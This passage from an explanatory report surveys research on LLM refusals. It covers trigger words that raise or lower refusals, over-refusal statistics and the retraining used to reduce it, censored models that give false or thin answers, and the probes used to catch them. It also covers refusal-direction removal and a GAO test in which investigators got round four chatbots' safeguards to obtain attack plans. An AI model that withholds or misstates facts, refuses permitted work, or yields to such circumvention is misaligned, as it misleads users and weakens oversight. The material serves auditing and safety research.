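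In Qwen3.5 4B, sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest for refusal. "Bomb" scored higher than 97% of words. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", scored lowest. The researchers had guessed 24 words that might make refusal less likely, including educational, professional and authorisation terms, but none of these groups lowered refusals. Choosing test words by intuition would have missed the words that did lower refusals.

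### Testing the word list

A list of scores is useful only if it predicts refusals that weren't used to make it. In one test, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 words from across each model's list and added them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5 4B, words from the bottom 1% of the list lowered refusals by 16.5 points and words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7. The rank correlation between score and effect, which is 1 when two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.92. In the other models, it ranged from 0.54 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 0.96.

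The other test replaced words already in a prompt. The researchers took about 250 harmless OR-Bench prompts that most of the models refuse and used the list to find the highest-scoring word in each. A language model suggested up to ten synonyms without harmful associations, and the researchers substituted the one with the lowest score. As a control, they instead replaced the word whose score was closest to zero. Replacing the highest-scoring word lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the control.

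Llama 3.2 3B had the smallest drop, 5 points, but it refused only 12.7% of the original prompts, so the replacement removed about two fifths of its refusals. Qwen3.5 27B had the largest drop, but it refused 89.7% of the originals and lost only about a third of its refusals. Because a smaller drop doesn't mean that a model is less sensitive to words, a tester who compares models should report the original refusal rate next to the change.

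### Where the word list fails

The list is useful for finding which word to replace but poor for choosing the replacement. A synonym picked at random from the suggestions lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and the lowest-scoring synonym lowered them by only 2 to 8 points more. The difference in score between a word and its replacement did not predict how much refusals would fall.

Many replacements also changed what the user was asking for. Zhang and colleagues used two language models, neither of which had written the synonyms, to check whether each edited prompt still made the same request. GPT-6 Luna accepted only 33% of the list-guided replacements and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 53%, while both accepted over 80% of the control replacements. Part of the drop in refusals may therefore come from a milder request. Among the edits that both models accepted, replacing the word still lowered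 refusals by 5 to 20 points, which is better evidence that wording matters. No human annotators checked the models' decisions.

A word's score also depends on the prompts used to measure it, so a tester can't assume it applies to every request. When the researchers repeated the scoring with 40 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5 4B almost never refuses, the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the original ones. "Proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high, although they do not affect refusals, and the new scores predicted the effects of the 40 test words much less well (0.55 instead of 0.92).

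The lists also differ between models. Those of the other seven models had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the list for Qwen3.5 4B, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. All the words and prompts are in English, and scoring a word requires access to the model's activations. A tester with only black-box access can still add or replace words and count refusals, but doing this for 71,583 words would take a huge number of requests.

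### Claims of legal authority

The context around a request can also trigger a refusal. Prompting guides often advise users to say who they are. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, tested how this affects refusals in four small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers to keep case files confidential. They sent 1,000 harmless OR-Bench prompts on subjects such as violence, sex and crime, each one alone and with an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or legal counsel at a national supreme court.

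The supreme-court claim clearly raised refusals in three of the four models. The table gives the refusal rates without and with it.

| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% → 13.2% | 16.8% → 46.9% | 16.5% → 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% → 21.8% | 6.3% → 12.7% | 4.0% → 7.4% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% → 12.2% | 1.4% → 25.1% | 1.9% → 3.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% → 2.6% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.3% |

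Kucherenko and colleagues conclude that the effect is much weaker in German than in French, but the difference comes almost entirely from one of the four models, the open Swiss model Apertus. Across all four, refusals rose by an average of about 11 points in German and 15 in French. Llama's refusals rose more in German, and without Apertus the average rise is slightly larger in German.

The researchers also asked the models to extract information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. With the supreme-court claim, Llama's refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, from 12.5% to 23.4% in French, and from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. This time the rate rose least in German, so the effect of language depends on the task as well as the model. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without the claim.

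The models may not be reacting to legal authority in particular. Kucherenko and colleagues tested reworded versions of both claims on the prompts about sex, and these also increased refusals. But they did not test a neutral introduction, such as "I am a gardener", so the increase could come from any statement about the user, or from a longer and more formal prompt. Campbell's study of cyber defenders gives some support to the authority explanation, because prompts with explicit statements that the work was authorised were also refused more often.

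### The same forty digits in two formats

Harmless formatting can also trigger a refusal in a commercial product. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the model's own. He asked the model to complete sentences such as "I ate" followed by a 40-digit number and a fruit chosen at random from a list of four.

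None of the 2,304 requests that contained the number in its usual compact form led to a refusal, but 3,875 of 8,840 (44%) did when the prompt separated the same digits with spaces and asked the model to write them without the spaces. The API returned no text with these refusals and labelled them "cyber", which Anthropic uses for cybersecurity.

The two tests differed in more than spacing. The spaced version needed an extra instruction about removing the spaces, and Desyatirikov left two of the ten sentence openings out of the compact test because they had drawn so many refusals in the spaced version. The gap would probably be smaller than 44 points if both tests used the same eight openings, but it would not disappear, because 36.8% of requests with those openings were refused when they contained a different spaced number.

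Desyatirikov attributes the refusals to Anthropic's safety classifier. The requested answers were the same in both formats, which suggests the classifier reacted to the prompt, but he describes this as "indicated, not proved". The classifier may have flagged the spaced digits as an attempt to hide a message, though the study did not test this. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 refused none of the spaced requests, so the trigger seems to be specific to Fable 5.1 and its safeguards.

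Other changes in wording had similarly odd effects. Fable 5.1 refused none of 936 requests for two lines containing "the number made of twelve copies of the digit 7" and similar numbers. When the prompt instead described the digit as "written twelve times in a row", the model refused all eight trial requests. It refused 6 of 4,608 requests with spaced numbers of 25 digits, but 48% of those with 28 digits.

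No tester would have put fruit and long numbers on a list of sensitive topics. Desyatirikov found this trigger only because it disrupted his experiment. He varied the last digit of the number to detect the watermark, but refusals also depended on that digit. Under the rules he had set in advance, this made the main test inconclusive.

### Requests near the refusal boundary

The same trigger can have a large effect on one request and almost none on another. If a word multiplies the odds of refusal by four, it raises a 50% refusal rate to 80%, but it raises a 1% rate only to about 4% and hardly changes a 99% rate. On prompts that a model refuses about half the time, like those Zhang and colleagues used to test their word list, a word can noticeably raise or lower the refusal rate. A tester who tries a word only on plainly harmless requests may wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

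In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested how stable refusals are under small changes in wording. He took 65 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, and wrote 25 variants of each. In 3,274 runs, both models still refused about 95% of the variants. But 28% of the GPT-4o prompts and 32% of the GPT-4.1 prompts had at least one variant that the model answered fully or in part.

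The instability was concentrated in a minority of prompts. GPT-4o answered 4.4% of the variants, and 28% of the original prompts had at least one answered variant. If every variant had been equally likely to be answered, that share would have been about 67%. Most of the prompts were probably far enough from the boundary between refusing and answering that none of the changes affected the outcome.

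However, Heverin did not repeat the original wording 25 times for comparison. Larsen got mixed labels even from identical prompts, so some of the changes in Heverin's study may be random. Some variants also asked for something slightly different from the original. Heverin's study is exploratory and covers two older models, but it supports testing several wordings of a request before concluding that a model always refuses it.

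### Whether a trigger is a cause

If a tester changes only one word and the refusal rate changes by more than chance can explain, the change of word caused the difference, but the tester still doesn't know why. In the wedding example, replacing "shoot" with "photograph" removes both the word and its second meaning, so the model may have refused because of the word itself or because it misread the question. To separate these explanations, the tester could use "shoot" where it can only refer to photography, as in "shoot a roll of film". If refusals stay high, the word itself is the more likely cause.

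Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that meaning is often involved in refusals. They added the ten highest-scoring words from their list based on ordinary prompts to harmless requests. In 98.6% of the resulting refusals, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, although the researchers had meant it to be irrelevant. Their direction also distinguished safe from unsafe *XSTest* prompts containing the word "kill" with an AUROC of at least 0.94, whereas a model that reacted only to the word would treat both kinds alike.

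Words that merely appear more often in refused requests, such as "trump" in Reuter and Schulze's study of ChatGPT, are weaker evidence of what triggers a refusal. A tester could replace the name with that of a less controversial politician in many otherwise identical questions. If the refusal rate stayed the same, the name was probably only correlated with refusals. If it fell, the name mattered in those questions, but the tester still wouldn't know whether the model reacts to the name itself or to the controversy around the person.

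## Detecting what a model withholds without refusing

A model can respond to a sensitive question with a false or thin answer, and a refusal count records that as compliance. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared three generations of one model family on politically sensitive questions about China. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while a score for repeating the Chinese Communist Party's account rose to 5 on a scale of 1 to 5.

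The rise is less certain than the fall because a single AI judge gave the scores. In a related check, AI judges found political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did, so Frank treats the scores as rough rankings.

To show soft censorship, an auditor has to establish that an answer is false or incomplete and that the model had the information to do better.

### Withheld or unknown

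A model that gives a false account of a protest may be withholding the truth or may never have learned it. To find out which, an auditor can ask the same question many times and see whether the true answer ever appears. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. When asked about the Uyghurs, Qwen3 usually made false claims but occasionally answered truthfully, which suggests that it had learned the facts and was trained to suppress them.

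This argument is stronger for facts that are hard to guess. A model that guesses whether a dissident went to prison will often be right, but it is very unlikely to guess the name of Charter 08, the manifesto that led to Liu Xiaobo's detention in 2008. Models also give inconsistent answers on subjects they have only partly learned. An auditor can check for this by asking about equally obscure events that are not censored. Frank used matched questions like these, for example pairing Tiananmen Square with the Kent State University shootings in the United States.

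A model may have information that never appears in its answers. Over ten answers per question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models mentioned 26.5% of the facts that Casademunt and colleagues were looking for. After they fine-tuned it on general examples of honesty, it mentioned 73.2%. The examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so they could not have taught it the missing facts.

Frank removed a direction associated with political sensitivity from the activations of four models. Three then gave accurate answers, but the fourth made up history in 72% of its responses. He concludes that this model's factual knowledge is entangled with its censorship, though a model that lacked the knowledge might behave the same way.

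### Ninety questions with reference facts

Casademunt and colleagues built a test that measures false and missing information directly. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong, Hong Kong and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept 100 questions with the lowest average scores, limiting the number per topic. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

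The list of what a good answer might contain came from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not share the censorship. It answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims. A claim stayed on the list if it came up at least three times and passed a fact check by Gemini 3 Flash. This produced over 1,500 reference facts, or about 17 per question.

Gemini 3 Flash then compared each of the tested model's answers with the list and marked each fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted. Vague statements counted as omissions. If a question has ten reference facts and an answer mentions four, omits five and contradicts one, the answer is 40% complete and contains a falsehood.

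Scores for single answers show what a user would typically get. To measure how much a persistent auditor could find out, Casademunt and colleagues also pooled ten answers to each question. They counted a fact as mentioned if more answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. Pooling reveals facts that a model seldom mentions. If a model states a fact in 15% of its answers and never contradicts it, the chance that at least one of ten answers contains it is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

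Pooled scores can still understate a model's knowledge. If two answers state a fact and five contradict it, the fact counts as contradicted, even though the two correct answers suggest that the model has the information.

The table gives the results without any attempt to make the models more truthful. GPT-4.1-mini is the uncensored reference.

| Model | Refusals | Answers contradicting a fact | Facts mentioned, single answer | Facts mentioned, ten pooled | Facts contradicted, ten pooled |
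|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 3.9% | 82.0% | 97.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 68.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6% | 45.4% | 14.1% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 14.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 43.9% | 24.5% | 41.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0% | 43.8% | 25.4% | 39.5% | 32.2% |

Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time, but more than a third of its answers contradicted at least one reference fact. The pooled scores also distinguish two kinds of censorship: contradicting facts and omitting them. DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3 model mentioned almost the same share of facts, but the Qwen model contradicted many of the rest, while DeepSeek-R1 omitted about half of all the facts.

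Casademunt and colleagues left out DeepSeek-R1-70B because it gave false answers much less often than the full-sized R1. Rager and colleagues had mapped a long list of topics that DeepSeek-R1-70B refuses, so a model can refuse many topics without being especially prone to falsehoods.

Several techniques made the models' answers more truthful, but none removed all the falsehoods. For each of the three largest models, the most effective technique raised the pooled share of facts mentioned to between 80.5% and 92.0%, so these models had also been withholding a lot of information.

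### How the facts and questions affect the scores

The reference facts come from one model's answers. If GPT-4.1-mini rarely makes a true and important point, that point is not on the list, and a censored model is not penalized for omitting it. The fact check removes some errors, but if both models make the same mistake, a correct answer counts as a contradiction. Some entries are closer to judgments than facts, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion.

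Noels and colleagues used agreement among most of their models as the standard for political figures. That standard depends less on any one model than a list from a single uncensored model does, but the single-model list keeps facts that many models suppress. GPT-4.1-mini's score of 97.8% is high partly because the model was compared with a list of its own claims.

The choice of questions matters even more for interpreting the results. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3-32B tended to answer falsely, so its 36.6% does not estimate how often it gives false answers about Chinese politics in general. When selecting questions, they also scored a refusal 50 out of 100 and a false answer close to zero, which favoured questions the model answered falsely over those it always refused. This suits a test of lie detectors, which needs both true and false answers, but it makes the refusal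 rates in the table unrepresentative too.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

Writing reference facts for every question is slow, and an auditor may not know the truth. Casademunt and colleagues therefore tested whether the censored models could recognise their own false answers. In one version, they showed the model its answer as if another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the other, which they call confession, they asked the model in the same conversation whether its last response contained anything inaccurate or biased.

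GPT-4.1-mini judged the same answers to give an approximate upper bound. The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers a method flags and the share of truthful answers it does not flag. Random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: untruthful flagged | Truthful flagged | Balanced accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: untruthful flagged | Truthful flagged | Balanced accuracy |
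|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Own answer, shown as another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Linear probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B came within 5.5 points of the upper bound when it judged its own answers as if another model had written them. Casademunt and colleagues also describe the smaller model's result as close, but its gap was 13 points. That gap is uncertain because the model gave few truthful answers. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 31, and it wrongly flagged nine of them.

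The wording of the question made a large difference. In the confession version, the smaller model admitted to errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. An auditor who tried only this version would have concluded that the model could not recognise its own falsehoods.

The test covers only fairly clear cases. An answer counted as truthful if it scored over 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half the reference facts and contradicted none. It counted as untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half the facts. The test therefore excludes an otherwise complete answer with one false claim, although a user might find such a claim especially hard to spot. Casademunt and colleagues report broadly similar results with other definitions, including one that covers every answer.

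Recognising a false answer also suggests that a model has the correct information, but this evidence is indirect. The question covered bias and evasion as well as accuracy, so a model could flag an answer because it sounds like an official statement, without having the facts that the answer leaves out.

As with rare refusals, false alarms would be a bigger problem on ordinary questions, where falsehoods are rarer. If 5% of answers were untruthful and a judge had Qwen3-32B's error rates, about two thirds of the answers it flagged would be truthful.

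### Probes trained on unrelated falsehoods

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, takes less compute because the model doesn't have to write an assessment of its answer. Casademunt and colleagues trained a probe on 306 pairs of conversations about general facts. Both conversations in a pair contained the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other.

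The probe did about as well as self-judgement on the smaller Qwen3 model but 15 points worse on Qwen3-32B. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, it flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful answers on censored topics, so it may be partly detecting the political subject matter. It also did poorly on a public set of true and false answers, with an AUROC of 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one, where 0.5 is chance.

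A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is no evidence that it detects censorship. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts to separate politically sensitive questions from neutral ones, and they classified every prompt correctly. Probes trained to separate food from technology also made no errors, and neither did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a classifier with 4,096 numbers per activation can easily separate 48 examples. On topics left out of training, the probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while those with the real labels still scored well. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new material.

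*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used far more training data, with 163,016 conversations of many kinds. In nearly all of them, a reader can tell from the conversation or from common knowledge whether the assistant's last statement is true, for example when an assistant misreports an earlier result. The researchers wanted to know whether the probes would also catch falsehoods that an auditor can identify only by knowing what the model believes.

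In one test, they reused the 90 questions on five Qwen3.5 models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after each answer, supplied "Yes" and "No" in turn as the response, and compared the probe's scores for the two. All four types of probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model with at least 9 billion parameters. For the smallest model, with 2 billion, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80.

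Hollinsworth and colleagues based these scores only on answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 rated below 10 or above 90 for deceptiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100. This excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including those that mixed the official account with some independent reporting. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences between the questions may have made honest and deceptive answers easier to separate. Claude Haiku 4.5 also counted evasion and one-sided official accounts as deceptive, so a high rating does not establish that the model believed its statements were false.

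The types of probe differed more at thresholds set on the training data to flag 5% of honest responses. Two types caught all of Kimi K3's deceptive answers, but the linear probes caught 17%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues assume in this test that an auditor has only Chinese models available and that these would not flag politically motivated falsehoods. The self-judgement results and their own baseline both cast doubt on that assumption. The baseline compares how probable the model finds "No" and "Yes" after the question about truthfulness. It reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Kimi K3 and 0.70 to 0.96 on the Qwen models, so the probes' advantage was on the larger Qwen models.

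Probes need access to activations, which companies are reluctant to give outsiders. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much access is enough by training lie detectors for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The detectors first used only the text of the reply, then also token probabilities, and then activations from one layer after another, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Adding that first layer made the biggest difference. On kinds of lies that were missing from the training data, more layers did not always help, so an auditor with full access may still miss a new kind of lie.

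## Uses, misuse and disclosure

Developers, red teams, companies choosing a model and outside auditors test whether a model refuses harmless requests and whether it answers harmful ones. Both kinds of test help the developer correct the model, but finding harmful requests it answers can also help people who want those answers. How much testers can safely publish therefore depends largely on which kind of mistake they found.

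### The cost of refusals to users

A company that builds a product on a language model may lose users when the model refuses. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this loss from two public collections of real conversations with 15 models. He couldn't simply compare users who met a refusal with users who got an answer, because people who send risky requests are less likely to continue whatever the model does. But chance partly decides whether a model refuses a given prompt, and Kireyev treated this as a natural experiment. For the conversations that began with a refusal, he wanted to know

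effect = share of users who wrote again − share who would have written again after an answer

Nobody can observe what share of refused users would have written again if the model had answered them. Kireyev estimated this share from similar prompts that the same model had answered, adjusting for each prompt's content and moderation risk score. If 40% of the refused users wrote again and an estimated 50% would have done so after an answer, the refusals reduced re-engagement by 10 percentage points.

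The study covered 19 combinations of a model and a group of conversations, and 13 of them gave precise enough estimates. In seven of these 13, a refusal reduced re-engagement by 3 to 17 points. In the other six, it had no distinguishable effect. The largest reduction was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The reduction was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimate was close to zero.

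The adjustment made a large difference for some models. Users of Koala 13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only 3 points and could have been zero. The loss also depends on who is using the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample with many more risky prompts.

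A hidden difference between refused and answered prompts could still distort these estimates. In six of the 13 combinations, it could overturn the result only if it more than tripled the odds of refusal between similar prompts. A smaller effect would be enough in the other seven. The conversations are all in English and come from platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the figures may not apply to an ordinary consumer product. A company can repeat the analysis on its own logs, and Kireyev puts the labelling cost at about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

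Re-engagement is also an odd measure of how much a refusal hurts the user. It counts someone who angrily repeats a refused request as engaged and someone who leaves after getting a good answer as lost. In one group of GPT-3.5 Turbo users, 78% of the non-empty messages sent after a refusal were attempts to retry or escalate the request. Because Kireyev studied only prompts with some sign of risk, his figures also mix over-refusals with refusals that the developer would want to keep. A company could therefore raise re-engagement by answering more harmful requests, a misuse that Kireyev warns about.

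### Training away over-refusal

To reduce over-refusals, developers need examples of them, which they can get from prompt sets and trigger searches. Two studies from 2026 show how such examples can change a model's training.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, consider a public-sector assistant that should refuse to write targeted political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They first trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals of harmful political requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, and its average rate of unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, up from 2%, a problem the other tests would not have revealed.

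To teach the model a narrower refusal boundary, the researchers turned each harmful training prompt into two versions, a paraphrase that the model should refuse and a harmless request on a closely related topic. They trained the model to imitate refusals of the harmful versions and penalised it for departing from the original model's responses to the harmless ones.

In a test on 1,539 new pairs, adding the boundary pairs to the training data cut refusals of the harmless versions from 32.9% to 4.2%, but it also cut refusals of the harmful versions from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests, while the number of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose by half, from about 125 to 189. Many developers would accept that trade-off for political persuasion, but probably not for help with weapons.

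In this comparison, the training sets with and without boundary pairs were not perfectly matched, so other differences between them may have contributed to the change. WildGuard both filtered the training responses and scored the test, so the model may have learned to match that classifier's criteria for a refusal.

The source of the harmless examples also mattered. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers taken from another dataset with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself, over-refusal on *XSTest* fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

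Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, observe, like Chen and colleagues, that training a model to refuse a harmful request also pushes it towards refusing harmless look-alikes. To counter this, they add a stage before the usual safety training that adjusts the model to move the activations of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart at a middle layer, with the strongest push for the hardest pairs. The later layers stay fixed. Standard safety training follows, with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe responses.

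The table compares models that had only the standard training with models that had the extra stage first. In the last column, GPT-4o mini chose between the two models' responses to ordinary instructions, so 50% would mean no difference in quality.

| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Preferred over standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
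| Qwen2.5 7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

Safety barely declined, but the judge preferred the two larger models' responses less often, and all three models lost 3 to 6 points on a set of basic science questions. The alternatives that Lu and colleagues tested also had drawbacks. A method that removes an over-refusal direction from the activations of Qwen2.5 7B matched their method on OR-Bench and scored only a point lower on safety, but the judge preferred its responses 35.7% of the time. A phrase filter that counts only refusals would have given the two methods equal scores.

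Neither study shows that these repairs work on a large commercial model. Both recommend that developers measure refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests together, because training can improve one rate at the expense of the other.

### Choosing what to test

A red team usually has far more possible requests than it can try. In refusal-aware red teaming, it uses the model's refusals to decide which ones to try. The team compares the model's decision to refuse or answer with a separate judge's opinion of whether the request is harmful. It may use a probe to read the model's decision from the activations. If the model refuses a request the judge considers harmless, the team may have found an over-refusal. If the model is ready to answer a request the judge considers harmful, its safeguards may have a gap. The team then generates more requests of the kind on which the model and judge disagree.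 A person still has to read these disagreements because some will be the judge's mistakes.

Earlier results also suggest that a red team should concentrate on a minority of its prompts. In Heverin's study, all the variants that GPT-4o answered came from 28% of the original prompts. Trying a few variants of every prompt first would identify many of these, and the red team could then use most of its remaining requests on them.

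A company buying access to a model only needs to know whether the model will do that company's work. A protein laboratory will learn more from Weidener and colleagues' prompts than from a general safety score, and more still from its own requests. Suppose the laboratory sends 100 typical requests and the model refuses none. A model that refused 3% of such requests would still answer all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97 to the hundredth power), so the laboratory can't rule out a refusal rate of nearly 3%. At 1,000 requests a day, that could mean nearly 30 refusals.

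The buyer also has to test the product it will use, with the same provider, system prompt and filters, and repeat the test after updates, because a new version may refuse requests that the old one answered. A newer version of Claude Opus, for example, refused some of the protein prompts that an older version had answered.

Outside auditors look for behaviour that a developer has missed or prefers not to publicise, such as unequal treatment of political leaders. Rager and colleagues describe their crawler as a tool for alignment auditing, which means searching for unintended behaviour without a list of expected failures. They argue that future regulation needs to include such searches, and their best evidence is the refusals they found in Perplexity's "decensored" model.

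### What the results give away

Developers can use a table of refusal rates by topic to find weak safeguards, and so can attackers. The table is only a rough guide for both, however. A topic with a low refusal rate is a sensible place for an attacker to start, but Liu and colleagues found that a topic with a high rate may be no better protected against rephrased requests.

Results about over-refusal carry much less risk. Knowing that a model refuses to help make a human protein more stable doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The risk from studies of trigger words is somewhere in between, because a list of words that make refusals less likely can help a student get an answer about server security but might also help someone disguise a harmful request.

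Publication can also spoil a test, because developers can train on its prompts. Lu and colleagues used the harmless prompts from *XSTest* in their extra training stage. The smallest model's compliance rose from 73% to 98% on *XSTest* but only from 72% to 83% on OR-Bench, which it had not been trained on. They report the overlap, but a developer who did not could present the 98% as evidence that over-refusal had almost disappeared.

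Auditors can protect a test by keeping some prompts private or by writing new ones each time. However, other researchers can't check whether private prompts are fair, and a prompt sent to a hosted model still passes through the developer's servers.

### Hosted models and released weights

The danger of publishing a weakness depends heavily on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can add a filter, change the system prompt or replace the weights, and every user gets the new version. It can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. An attack that uses a published weakness may therefore stop working within days.

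A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. It can fix the next version, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or see how they use them. Research that locates a refusal direction increases the risk of misuse, because anyone with the weights can use that direction to disable many refusals. Before releasing weights, a developer should therefore ask whether the model would be acceptable with its refusals removed.

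Researchers still have good reasons to publish work on refusal directions. The basic technique is public and simple, so keeping a new measurement secret would do little to prevent misuse. Developers have also learned from this research that refusals in released models are fragile, which they need to know before a release. The case for caution is stronger when a paper makes removing refusals noticeably easier or more reliable than it already is, particularly for a model with dangerous knowledge.

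Control over a hosted model is also limited. The US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. The office tested this on four commercial chatbots the following spring.

### A government test with the prompts withheld

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tried to obtain plans for an attack. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a bomb scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four responded with safeguards such as refusals, deleted text or a suspended account, but the investigators used common techniques to get round them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. They then checked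 the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts.

The report, dated 16 October and released on 18 November 2026, gives the results but not the prompts or techniques, and identifies the chatbots only as platforms A to D. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, GAO was concerned that more detail could help others repeat the experiments. Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* quotes Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's technology audits, as saying that there was a "rigorous internal debate" about releasing the work, but that staying quiet would be like "putting your head in the sand".

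The tests show why a refusal rate is little guide to what a persistent user can obtain. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Walsh recalled that one company had sorted the responses to more than 300 prompts and found that a third were refusals, a third were benign answers and a third steered the investigators towards something less harmful. By that count, the safeguards worked most of the time, but the investigators still got what they wanted.

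OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and judged that three fell short of its policies. That is less than 1%, but a person planning an attack needs only a few useful answers. OpenAI also objected that the report did not clearly separate what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. This objection has some merit, since MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* confirms that the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. GAO replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

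Anthropic mainly objected that GAO had no comparison group. To measure uplift, the help a tool gives beyond what a person could do without it, GAO would have needed other people to try the same task with only a search engine. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges on its summary page that the information was not new, but claims that the chatbots assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. That claim is plausible, but GAO's tests did not measure it. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful and said that measuring the speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

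GAO also acknowledged that its tests covered one point in time, were too few for statistical analysis and could not be used to rank the chatbots, since the scenarios differed. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that it moderates paid American accounts like GAO's less strictly than free or foreign ones because it considers them a lower risk. If so, a test through another kind of account might have produced different results, so auditors should report which kind they used.

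One of the four companies suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. All four said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. OpenAI sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. It said the new model refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses. IBTimes UK notes that the report contains no independent check of this.

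### How much to publish

Withholding the prompts made it harder for attackers to copy GAO's tests, but it also made the results harder to check and the weaknesses harder to fix. Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. A developer can use such detail without the public seeing it. Security researchers have long handled software flaws this way, giving the maker the details first and publishing them after a repair or a deadline.

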